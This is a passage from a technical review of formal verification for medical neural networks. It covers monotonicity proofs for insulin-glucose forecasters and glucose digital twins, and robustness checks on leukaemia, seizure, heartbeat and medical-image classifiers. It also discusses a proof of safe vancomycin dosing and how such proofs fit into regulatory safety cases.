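For a network with one hidden layer, the solver doesn't need two copies of the network, because the slope is a weighted sum of the neurons' binary switches. In the toy network, the slope with respect to insulin is −a₁ + 2a₂. Its maximum is +2, when only the second neuron is active. This agrees with the rise of 0.2 found with the twin encoding for a step of 0.1.

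The certified networks were at least as accurate as sign-constrained networks of the same size on all four test problems:

| Prediction | Measure | Sign-constrained | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | accuracy | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Comments on a blog post | RMSE | 0.168 | 0.158 |
| Loan default | accuracy | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Disease on a chest X-ray | accuracy | 64.7% | 66.3% |

These are averages over three training runs. The last problem is the only medical one. Its property is that the predicted chance of disease must not fall as age or the number of follow-up examinations increases. Results on this problem varied between runs by about as much as the two methods differed, so the gain is uncertain.

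The sign rule would have rejected four networks that passed, because in each, 28% to 43% of the paths from the monotonic inputs had a negative weight product.

Liu and colleagues also show why the solver is necessary. They trained a network to predict reoffending with a penalty for violating monotonicity, but without proving that the network was monotonic. They then plotted its response to each of the four monotonic inputs for one person. Every plot moved in the right direction, but the solver found a combined change to the inputs that moved the prediction the wrong way.

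Verifying a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons took less than four seconds. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into pairs of layers and verify each pair separately. If every pair is monotonic, so is the whole network, but a monotonic network can contain pairs that are not, so this method can reject a network that is monotonic. A developer of a glucose network with 16 hidden neurons could avoid this problem by using the twin encoding on the whole network.

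The certificate covers less than the sign rule because it applies only to the range the solver searched. Developers of a glucose-forecasting network would have to include every dose the pump can deliver in that range. The loop may also fail to produce a useful network, since a heavy enough penalty can lead to one that ignores insulin.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead takes any trained ReLU network and enforces the property when the network makes a prediction. For insulin, one simple way to do this would be to replace the forecast for each dose with the lowest forecast for that dose or any smaller one. The corrected forecast could then never rise with the dose. For the toy network at 80 mg/dL, it would stay at 120 mg/dL where the original rises to 130, so the incorrect rise would be gone, but the forecast still wouldn't fall as the dose increased.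 The device would also have to search over doses each time it made a forecast.

### A simulator made of ten small networks

*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) applies the twin encoding to a more ambitious model, a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of a particular patient on which a clinician could try out doses. The model has to simulate the patient's glucose over several hours, so an error at one step can affect all later ones.

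The researchers started from a simulator with eight equations for insulin and glucose, and added two for the absorption of food. They replaced each equation with a network that has one hidden layer. Each network receives only the quantities that appear in its equation and returns a rate of change. The program multiplies each rate by five minutes to update all ten quantities, then repeats.

Insulin passes through two stages under the skin, S₁ and S₂, and then into the blood. There it drives three effects. X₁ moves glucose from the blood into tissue, X₂ makes the tissue use glucose, and X₃ reduces the liver's output. Q₁ is glucose in the blood plasma and Q₂ is glucose in tissue. In simplified form, their equations are:

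- rate of Q₁ = −X₁Q₁ + kQ₂ + food + liver output × (1 − X₃) − other losses
- rate of Q₂ = X₁Q₁ − kQ₂ − X₂Q₂

The training data came from 323,400 simulated days. The simulations varied the size of insulin boluses and their timing, from the start of a meal to 45 minutes later. This variation avoids much of the problem with patient records, where insulin and food nearly always rise together.

The equations also supply the properties to verify. S₁ should fill faster when the pump delivers more insulin, for example, and should empty faster when it holds more. For each such property, the researchers had the Gurobi solver look for the worst violation. They repeated the tests on inputs outside the training range. The table gives the largest error they reported for each network:

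| Quantity | Hidden neurons | Largest reported error |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, insulin under the skin, first stage | 174 | 0.01 mU/kg |
| S₂, insulin under the skin, second stage | 60 | 0.000009 mU/kg |
| Insulin in the blood | 197 | 0.00002 mU/L |
| X₁, movement of glucose into tissue | 191 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per minute |
| X₂, use of glucose in tissue | 101 | none |
| X₃, reduction of the liver's output | 127 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
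| Q₁, glucose in plasma | 248 | 0.02 mg/dL |
| Q₂, glucose in tissue | 80 | 0.00002 mmol/kg |
| Food, first stage | 149 | none |
| Food, second stage | 140 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ mmol/kg per minute |

The researchers call the two networks without errors fully conformant and the other eight partially conformant. The errors look negligible, because 0.01 mU/kg is only 0.0007 units of insulin for a person weighing 70 kg.

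### How small is a small error?

MILP solvers cannot reliably detect extremely small differences, so Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues ignore errors below a threshold. For each network, they set the threshold to the smallest non-zero five-minute change in that network's quantity in the training data. "Fully conformant" therefore means that the solver found no error above the threshold, which is weaker than a proof that the error is zero. The threshold has no clinical meaning. It depends on the dataset, and adding data can only lower it.

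The researchers set the test step, δ, to only ten times the smallest possible change in the input. A step that small can produce only a tiny error, so the error has to be compared with the correct response to the same step. The detailed results allow this for the effect of X₂ on tissue glucose, where the correct response is a fall. Within the training range, the largest rise was 0.00001 mmol/kg and the largest fall was 0.00002 mmol/kg. If the two tests covered the same inputs, the largest wrong response was half the size of the largest correct one.

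Errors can also add up over a larger change in the input. With an error of 0.02 mg/dL per step, a change of 100 steps could raise the output by up to 2 mg/dL. Later time steps could add more.

The 0.02 mg/dL for plasma glucose comes from a test of whether the rate of Q₁ *rises* with X₁. In the equation the rate falls, so a correct network should fail that test. In the test for a fall, the reported error was only 10⁻¹² mg/dL. The researchers tested some inputs in both directions because rescaling the data had made some values negative. But their rescaling subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which cannot turn a fall into a rise. If the test for a fall covered the whole range, this part of the network is better than the table suggests, but if it covered only part, the correct property remains unchecked in the rest.

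The researchers computed each error by running the network on the inputs that the solver returned. They describe this as a falsification approach, meaning a search for counterexamples. It confirms that an error of that size exists, but only the solver's proven bound can guarantee that no larger one exists.

### Do correct parts make a correct whole?

Even if all ten networks had passed without any error, that would not prove that more insulin lowers simulated glucose, because insulin has two opposing effects on plasma glucose through X₁. X₁ lowers plasma glucose directly, but it also raises tissue glucose, some of which later returns to the plasma. The signs alone do not determine which effect is stronger.

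Suppose that extra insulin removes 10 mg/dL from the plasma and that the tissue network responds by adding the equivalent of 15 mg/dL. If nearly all of that 15 mg/dL later returns to the plasma, glucose there ends up almost 5 mg/dL higher than without the extra insulin, even though each separate response had the right direction.

The original equations rule this out because X₁ only moves glucose. The term X₁Q₁ is subtracted in one equation and added in the other, so no more than the original 10 mg/dL can come back. The two networks have no such constraint. A verifier could check whether they behave this way anyway by bounding how far the sum of their outputs rises with X₁, using a twin encoding with 328 hidden neurons per copy. A complete proof would also have to account for other terms, such as the loss of glucose through the kidneys, because glucose avoids that loss while it is in tissue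 and can return later.

The five-minute steps create another gap. The check on S₁ shows that it empties faster when it holds more insulin, but doesn't limit how much faster. If each extra unit in S₁ reduced its rate of change by more than 0.2 units per minute, a fuller S₁ would hold less insulin than an emptier one five minutes later. The twin encoding could exclude this by also bounding how much faster S₁ empties with each extra unit.

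### The personal network

The ten networks describe an average patient. To turn them into a digital twin of one patient, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues add an eleventh network, trained on two weeks of that patient's records. It has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, and the program adds its output to the rate of change of plasma glucose at every step. Its inputs include heart rate, sleep and time of day, but also X₁ and X₃, two of the insulin effects.

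The researchers report no verification of this network and no constraint on its signs, so it could cancel or reverse the response that they had checked in the other ten. It also learned from the kind of data that causes the problem. The participants had logged 44,133 meals, and the total rose to 51,497 after the researchers used an algorithm to find missing and mistimed ones. Only 11,205 meals kept their original size and time. When a detected meal was within 90 minutes of a bolus, the researchers moved the meal to the bolus's time, which makes the effects of meals and insulin even harder to separate.

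The personal network is also what makes the twins realistic. Over five-hour simulations for 394 people, the average share of time in each glucose range was:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Patients | Ten networks alone | With the personal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 70–180 | 74.4% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Above 180 | 22.6% | 33.1% | 22.4% |

The full twins matched the patients within margins set in advance, but the ten networks alone did not. The formally checked networks were therefore not accurate enough by themselves, and there is no proof that the property holds for the full twins. The match was also worse where dosing matters most. In simulations of meals, the twins spent 1.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 3.4% for the patients, so a clinician who tested doses on the twins might underestimate the risk of low glucose.

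The researchers simulated three meal sizes with three insulin doses each, and report that glucose after the meals responded as expected. They show only medians and the middle half of the twins, so some individual twins could respond the wrong way without this showing in the results. The personal network would be harder to verify than the others because it has 224 hidden neurons in three layers and each patient needs a separate check. Applying the sign rule to its X₁ and X₃ inputs would be much simpler.

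### Rewarding the right response

Other developers encourage the correct response during training and then test for it, without a proof. Zhang and colleagues train their network, PMB-NN, alongside a simple physiological equation:

rate of glucose = −k(G − G_b) − S × active insulin + c × active carbohydrate

G is current glucose, and G_b is the level it tends to return to. The researchers fit k, G_b, S and c to each patient and never let S or c become negative, so the equation always responds in the right direction. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of two squared differences, one between the network's forecast and measured glucose and the other between the network's forecast and the equation's. Only the network makes the final forecast.

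The second error compares forecasts on recorded inputs, so it doesn't measure how they respond to a changed dose. Two models can give the same forecasts on every record and still respond differently to insulin, as in the invented meal example. Even if both errors were zero, the response to insulin could still have the wrong sign. This is consistent with PMB-NN passing its direction tests in most windows but not all.

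The two errors would also change the network's weights in nearly opposite directions. On a scale from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, Zhang and colleagues found a typical value of −0.90 with basal insulin records and −0.83 without them. In another version, they halved the weight given to agreement and also fitted the equation directly to measured glucose. This did not significantly change the overall error, but it made the responses to insulin or carbohydrate less reliable in three of the settings they tested.

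The equation alone passed every direction test. With basal records, its typical error 60 minutes ahead was 28.0 mg/dL, compared with 25.0 mg/dL for PMB-NN. Replacing PMB-NN with the equation to guarantee the direction would therefore have increased the error by about 3 mg/dL.

*Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, a study of neural digital twins, applies a penalty directly to the network's responses to insulin and carbohydrate. It also hides glucose readings at random during training, which should make the network rely more on the treatment inputs. The study trains separate versions without the penalty and without the hiding, which can show how much each contributes. But a penalty on sampled inputs leaves the inputs between them unchecked, so Liu and colleagues follow their penalty with a solver.

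### A hard constraint without a neural network

*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a penalty. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases each forecast on similar past cases. The model starts from a linear trend, with a slope a for insulin, and adds a correction from each of N past cases.

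The correction from case i has a weight αᵢ and fades as the new input becomes less similar to that case. The slope of each fading curve with respect to insulin has a fixed maximum, M = σ²e^(−1/2)/ℓ, where σ² is the curve's height and ℓ its width. The corrections together can therefore change the slope of the forecast by at most M√(N·Σαᵢ²). If training keeps

a < −M√(N·Σαᵢ²),

the linear trend always outweighs them, and more insulin lowers the average forecast for every input. A similar constraint makes the forecast rise with carbohydrate.

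Cai and colleagues present this condition as equivalent to a negative slope, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient. It excludes some models that would respond correctly. A simpler limit, M·Σ|αᵢ|, is never larger and would exclude fewer models.

They tested the model on records from 95 hospital patients who injected their insulin, starting with only two days of data for each. In the patients with type 2 diabetes, the constraint reduced the average error after meals from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL and the overnight error from 30.1 to 28.4 mg/dL. With so little data, a correct constraint supplies information that the records lack.

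Nearly 100% of the constrained model's forecasts were physiologically sound, compared with 67.8% of the unconstrained model's in type 1 diabetes and 59.4% in type 2. The proof covers only a single step, which lasts 15 minutes after a bolus or an hour overnight. The model makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as an input. Extra insulin lowers the first prediction, but the constraint does not govern how the model responds to that lower glucose value at the next step. If the model predicts a strong enough rebound, a later forecast can be higher than it would have been without the extra insulin.

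## How far has verification reached in other medical models?

Researchers have verified small networks that classify leukaemia, seizures, heartbeats and medical images, and one that chooses antibiotic doses. Nearly all of this work concerns robustness, meaning that a small change to the input leaves the network's answer the same. The insulin check instead tests whether the answer moves in the right direction when the input changes. Almost no published work seems to verify networks that use intensive-care records, for example to predict sepsis or death.

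### Noise in a leukaemia classifier

An early medical example is *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019), which examines a network that distinguishes two types of acute leukaemia from measurements of five genes. The network has one hidden layer of 20 neurons. It was trained on 38 samples and classified 94% of 34 test samples correctly. *FANNet* uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to look for changes in the gene values that would alter the diagnosis.

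The analysis began with a wide range of noise and narrowed it until the checker proved that no counterexample remained. When every input could change by up to 11% of its value, all the correctly classified test samples kept their diagnosis. Some samples failed at higher noise levels, while others kept their diagnosis even at 50%.

The proof covers only whole percentages, so it excludes a change of 10.5%. With 23 possible changes for each of five genes, each sample has about 6.4 million combinations, few enough for a computer to run the network on all of them. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) would also cover fractional percentages, and a network with 20 hidden neurons would be small enough for this method.

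Naseer and colleagues also looked for patterns in the counterexamples. About 70% of the training samples were of one type of leukaemia, and noise was more likely to cause a wrong diagnosis in samples of the other type. One input never increased in the counterexamples, and another increased more often than it decreased. These patterns are unproven, because the researchers did not try to find every counterexample. All the inputs could also change at once, so the apparent effect of one gene may depend on the others. The insulin check avoids this problem by changing only one dose.

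### Making biosignal networks easier to verify

Brain and heart recordings (EEG and ECG) have far more input values. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, therefore changed the networks to make them easier to verify. They trained a separate network for each patient to detect seizures from EEG or abnormal heartbeats from ECG. They checked whether the label stays the same when every input value changes by up to a fixed amount.

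After training, they solved a linear program for each layer to minimize the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. For every recording in a validation set, the new weights had to preserve the network's answer and keep each neuron active or inactive as before. Approximate verifiers lose some precision at each neuron, and these losses grow less in a network with fewer connections.

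| | Seizures (EEG) | Abnormal heartbeats (ECG) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 23 | 14 |
| Input values | 2,048 | 320 |
| Average accuracy before | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Average accuracy after | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Increase in certified inputs with ERAN | up to 9 times | up to 34 times |
| Increase with SafeDeep, another approximate verifier | up to 24 times | up to 30 times |

Such large ratios can reflect a very low starting percentage. In the same study, the biggest gain on handwritten digits was 76-fold, from 0.5% of images to 38%. At a lower noise level, a smaller digit network improved only from 90.5% to 92.5%.

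Some of the gain is real robustness, and some is only that the network became easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues ran an exact verifier on a small digit-recognition network before and after the change, with 1,800 cases in all. No case got worse, and the verifier proved the changed network robust in 1,237. In 269 of these, the original network had a counterexample, so the network itself had improved. In another 927, the verifier had run out of time on the original.

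The seizure networks lost about three percentage points of accuracy. A clinician would need to know whether that loss comes from missed seizures or false alarms before accepting it. The noise model is also crude because it lets each value move independently, whereas a loose electrode disturbs many neighbouring values together.

### Changes that a scanner could produce

Medical images raise the same problem, because a different exposure brightens or darkens the whole picture. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, simulated realistic image faults for 12 datasets and nine types of imaging. Developers can test a network on these altered images, but each test covers only one fault at one strength. A verifier can cover a continuous range of strengths if linear constraints describe the change. For brightness, the constraint is

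xᵢ′ = xᵢ + β,

with the same β for every pixel i.

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam compared brightness shifts with independent pixel noise. They tested small classifiers for pneumonia on chest X-rays and for skin lesions, using 28 × 28 pixel images. For one pneumonia network, the verifiers reported 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and one under noise. They concluded that brightness shifts expose more severe failures.

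However, the brightness shifts were 5 or 10 grey levels out of 255, while the noise was between 1 and 5. A brightness shift of 5 levels is also a permitted noise pattern of 5 levels, so noise of that size can cause any failure that the shift can. The difference in the results must come from the larger shifts or from failures that the verifiers did not find.

Limiting verification to realistic changes is still useful because it lets a developer check larger changes. Suppose a classifier depends on the difference between two pixels. Noise of 10 levels can change that difference by 20, but a brightness shift of 10 leaves it the same as long as neither pixel reaches black or white. The classifier could fail verification because of noise that no scanner produces, yet pass for every change in brightness.

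Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, took on a much larger problem. Their network marks which voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, of a scan belong to a kidney. It has about 460,000 ReLUs. One of the changes they tested was beam hardening, an X-ray fault that makes the centre of a scan look too dark. The results for three scans were:

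| Change to the scan | Misclassified or undecided voxels, relative to kidney size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One or two of the brightest voxels turned almost black | 0–1% | 44–63 minutes |
| 50 bright voxels turned almost black (one scan) | 25% | 35 hours |
| A block of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels given a brightness of 100 to 102 | 17–28% | 18–159 hours |
| Centre darkened by 50 to 51 levels | 11–33% | 15–84 hours |
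| A block of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels given a brightness of 100 to 102 | unknown | over a week |
| Centre darkened by 50 to 150 levels, over more of the scan | unknown | ran out of memory |

The study's summary gives a maximum of 20% of voxels, but the detailed results reach 33%. In the 33% case, the method proved that 25 voxels get the wrong label and left none undecided. No completed run left more than three undecided. However, the ranges are very narrow, since a loss of 50 to 51 levels covers barely more than a single altered scan.

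Stuart and Duggirala shrank the scans to 32 voxels per side. They estimate that scans with 512 voxels per side would need a method at least a thousand times more efficient.

### Sampling instead of proof

For full-sized images, researchers have used statistical guarantees. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network with 14.8 million parameters that outlines the lungs on 512 × 512-pixel X-rays. Each analysis took 5.6 minutes on average. A network for retinal scans, with 5.5 million parameters, took 9.8 minutes.

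The method applies random changes to an image and builds a set around the resulting outputs. It then measures how far the outputs of 8,000 further samples fall outside that set, and widens the set by the second-largest error. Suppose that more than 0.1% of all random changes would still fall outside. The probability of seeing at most one such case among 8,000 would then be less than

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003.

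The researchers can therefore be 99.7% confident that the set contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random changes. This guarantee applies to one image at a time and to the distribution of changes they chose. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) include a related method in a general verification tool and warn that the method's set may omit some outputs.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, a 2026 study of realistic image faults, argues that probabilistic measures of robustness are more practical than worst-case ones. That is reasonable when the changes are random, as with sensor noise. It is less convincing for an insulin controller, because its search for the best dose may end at a rare input that random samples missed.

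*A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* uses a solver for a much narrower purpose, to check whether the recorded features and steps of a decision satisfy a list of rules. This can expose an inconsistent decision, but it does not show what the network would do with a slightly different scan.

### A proof about antibiotic doses

The work most similar to the insulin study is on vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property to verify is that the doses never push the concentration above a safe limit, however long treatment lasts.

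A network verifier cannot prove this alone, because the drug's concentration follows exponential curves and the number of doses has no limit. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the proof. In their model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration by at most κD, where κ depends on how the patient absorbs and clears the drug. If c is the current concentration and N the network's dose, the network has to satisfy

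c + κN ≤ safe limit

whenever c is itself within the limit. This is linear in the dose, so the verifier Marabou can check it. For example, with a limit of 20 mg/L, a current concentration of 12 and an invented κ of 0.0125, the network may give at most 640 mg.

The rest is proved in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the concentration is within the limit now and the next dose keeps it there, the same argument applies to every later dose. The argument requires enough time between doses for the concentration to peak before the next one.

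The result depends on a model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. The formula describes a drug taken by mouth, although hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. Kidney damage during treatment would also change κ. Sirman and colleagues treat temperature and white cell count as fixed because they do not appear in the safety limit, but the network uses both to choose the dose, so the proof needs to cover every value they could reach during treatment.

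A network that never gave vancomycin would pass this check. Preventing overdoses is only half of the clinical task, just as predicting the correct sign is only part of a useful glucose forecast.

### Why glucose suits this kind of check

Newcomb and Ochoa list no clinical field among the applications in the 46 studies they reviewed, although one of the studies describes FANNet. Their search terms may have missed some medical work. The study most like the insulin check used a MILP to test an avionics network for monotonicity and sorted the input space into regions where monotonicity holds, fails everywhere or fails in part.

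The medical networks differ greatly in size and in what researchers have tried to prove:

| Network | Input values | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose forecast (M1) | 14 | More insulin never raises the forecast |
| Leukaemia type | 5 genes | Noise does not change the diagnosis |
| Vancomycin dose | 5 | The dose never exceeds a safe amount |
| Heartbeat type | 320 | Noise does not change the label |
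| Seizure detection | 2,048 | Noise does not change the label |
| Kidney outline | 32,768 | A scan fault does not change any voxel's label |

Glucose forecasting combines a small network and few inputs with a direction of effect that nobody disputes. Few other clinical predictions have such a clear rule. For example, both low and high potassium are dangerous, so a network that predicts death should give a higher risk as potassium moves away from normal in either direction. A developer could check the low and high ranges separately, but would have to decide where each begins, and the checks would not constrain the network's predictions between them.

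The right direction can also depend on other variables. Extra fluid may help a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure but harm one with heart failure. The property then needs a condition, and the proof covers only patients who meet it.

The correct direction to check also depends on the model's purpose. Patients who receive drugs to raise their blood pressure are, on average, more likely to die than patients who do not need them. A network that only predicts death should therefore raise its estimate when a patient receives the drug, even if the drug helps. The same response would be a serious mistake in a network that chooses the dose. Glucose controllers use forecasts to choose doses, so developers can be sure that they should check the causal direction.

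In clinical records, changing one input alone may even be impossible. Mean blood pressure is roughly a third of the systolic value plus two thirds of the diastolic value, so a realistic change has to alter at least two of the three. A MILP can include this relation as a linear equation, but many relations between laboratory values are less exact.

Without agreement on which direction a prediction should move, a developer can still limit how far it moves. The twin encoding could test whether a small error in a potassium reading ever changes the predicted risk by more than two percentage points. Someone would have to justify that limit, whereas the insulin rule doesn't require choosing one.

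### Networks with memory

Even for glucose, these advantages apply mainly to small ReLU networks. The forecasters that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 included recurrent networks and a transformer, which are harder to verify.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the usual way to verify one, which is to unroll it into a separate copy of the recurrent layer for each step. A layer of 32 neurons that reads three hours of five-minute data becomes 36 copies with 1,152 neurons in total, or 2,304 in a twin encoding. Approximation errors can also build up. If each step made the bounds 10% wider, they would be about 31 times as wide after 36 steps.

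Another difficulty is that a MILP can only approximate the common recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU, because they multiply computed quantities together and use smooth curves in place of ReLUs. Only three of the 16 tools that Tumlin and colleagues compare, including their own, support recurrent networks.

Transformers use attention, which compares the steps in a sequence with one another. For 36 steps, that can mean 1,296 comparisons in each attention unit, each requiring products of computed quantities. NNV3 does not yet support attention. The leading verifier in the 2026 competition supports it but left many of the problems on small vision transformers unsolved.

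### From a proof to a safety case

A proof about a network becomes useful to a manufacturer as part of an assurance case, a structured argument that a device is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. For an insulin controller, the part that concerns the forecast might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
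| More insulin never raises the forecast for any input in the set | A solver's proof, or sign constraints on the weights |
| The controller uses only forecasts from inputs in the set | A check before each forecast, with a safe fallback dose |
| The device runs the verified network | Tests of the device on patient records and counterexamples |
| The forecast falls by about the right amount | Simulations and clinical data |
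| A wrong forecast cannot cause a large overdose | Separate limits on the dose |

The recorded history that ends in a steep drop lies outside the physiological limits, so a controller whose proof covers only inputs within those limits would need another way to choose the dose at that moment.

*When Certificates Fail* (2026), a paper on devices that decode signals from the nervous system, notes that a certificate can correctly bound how far an output moves and still be too loose to show that the device performs its task. It therefore recommends reporting certificates together with statistical tests and deliberate attempts to make the network fail. M3 also needs this additional evidence, because its proof would hold even if the model barely responded to insulin.

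Regulators have asked for safety arguments and evidence of robustness without requiring this kind of proof. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2014 guidance recommends that makers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case, but it does not address neural networks. The EU's AI Act requires, in general terms, that high-risk AI systems be resilient to errors and faults. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. None of these documents specifies which glucose histories or insulin doses a verifier should cover, so the manufacturer would have to choose the input set and defend it.
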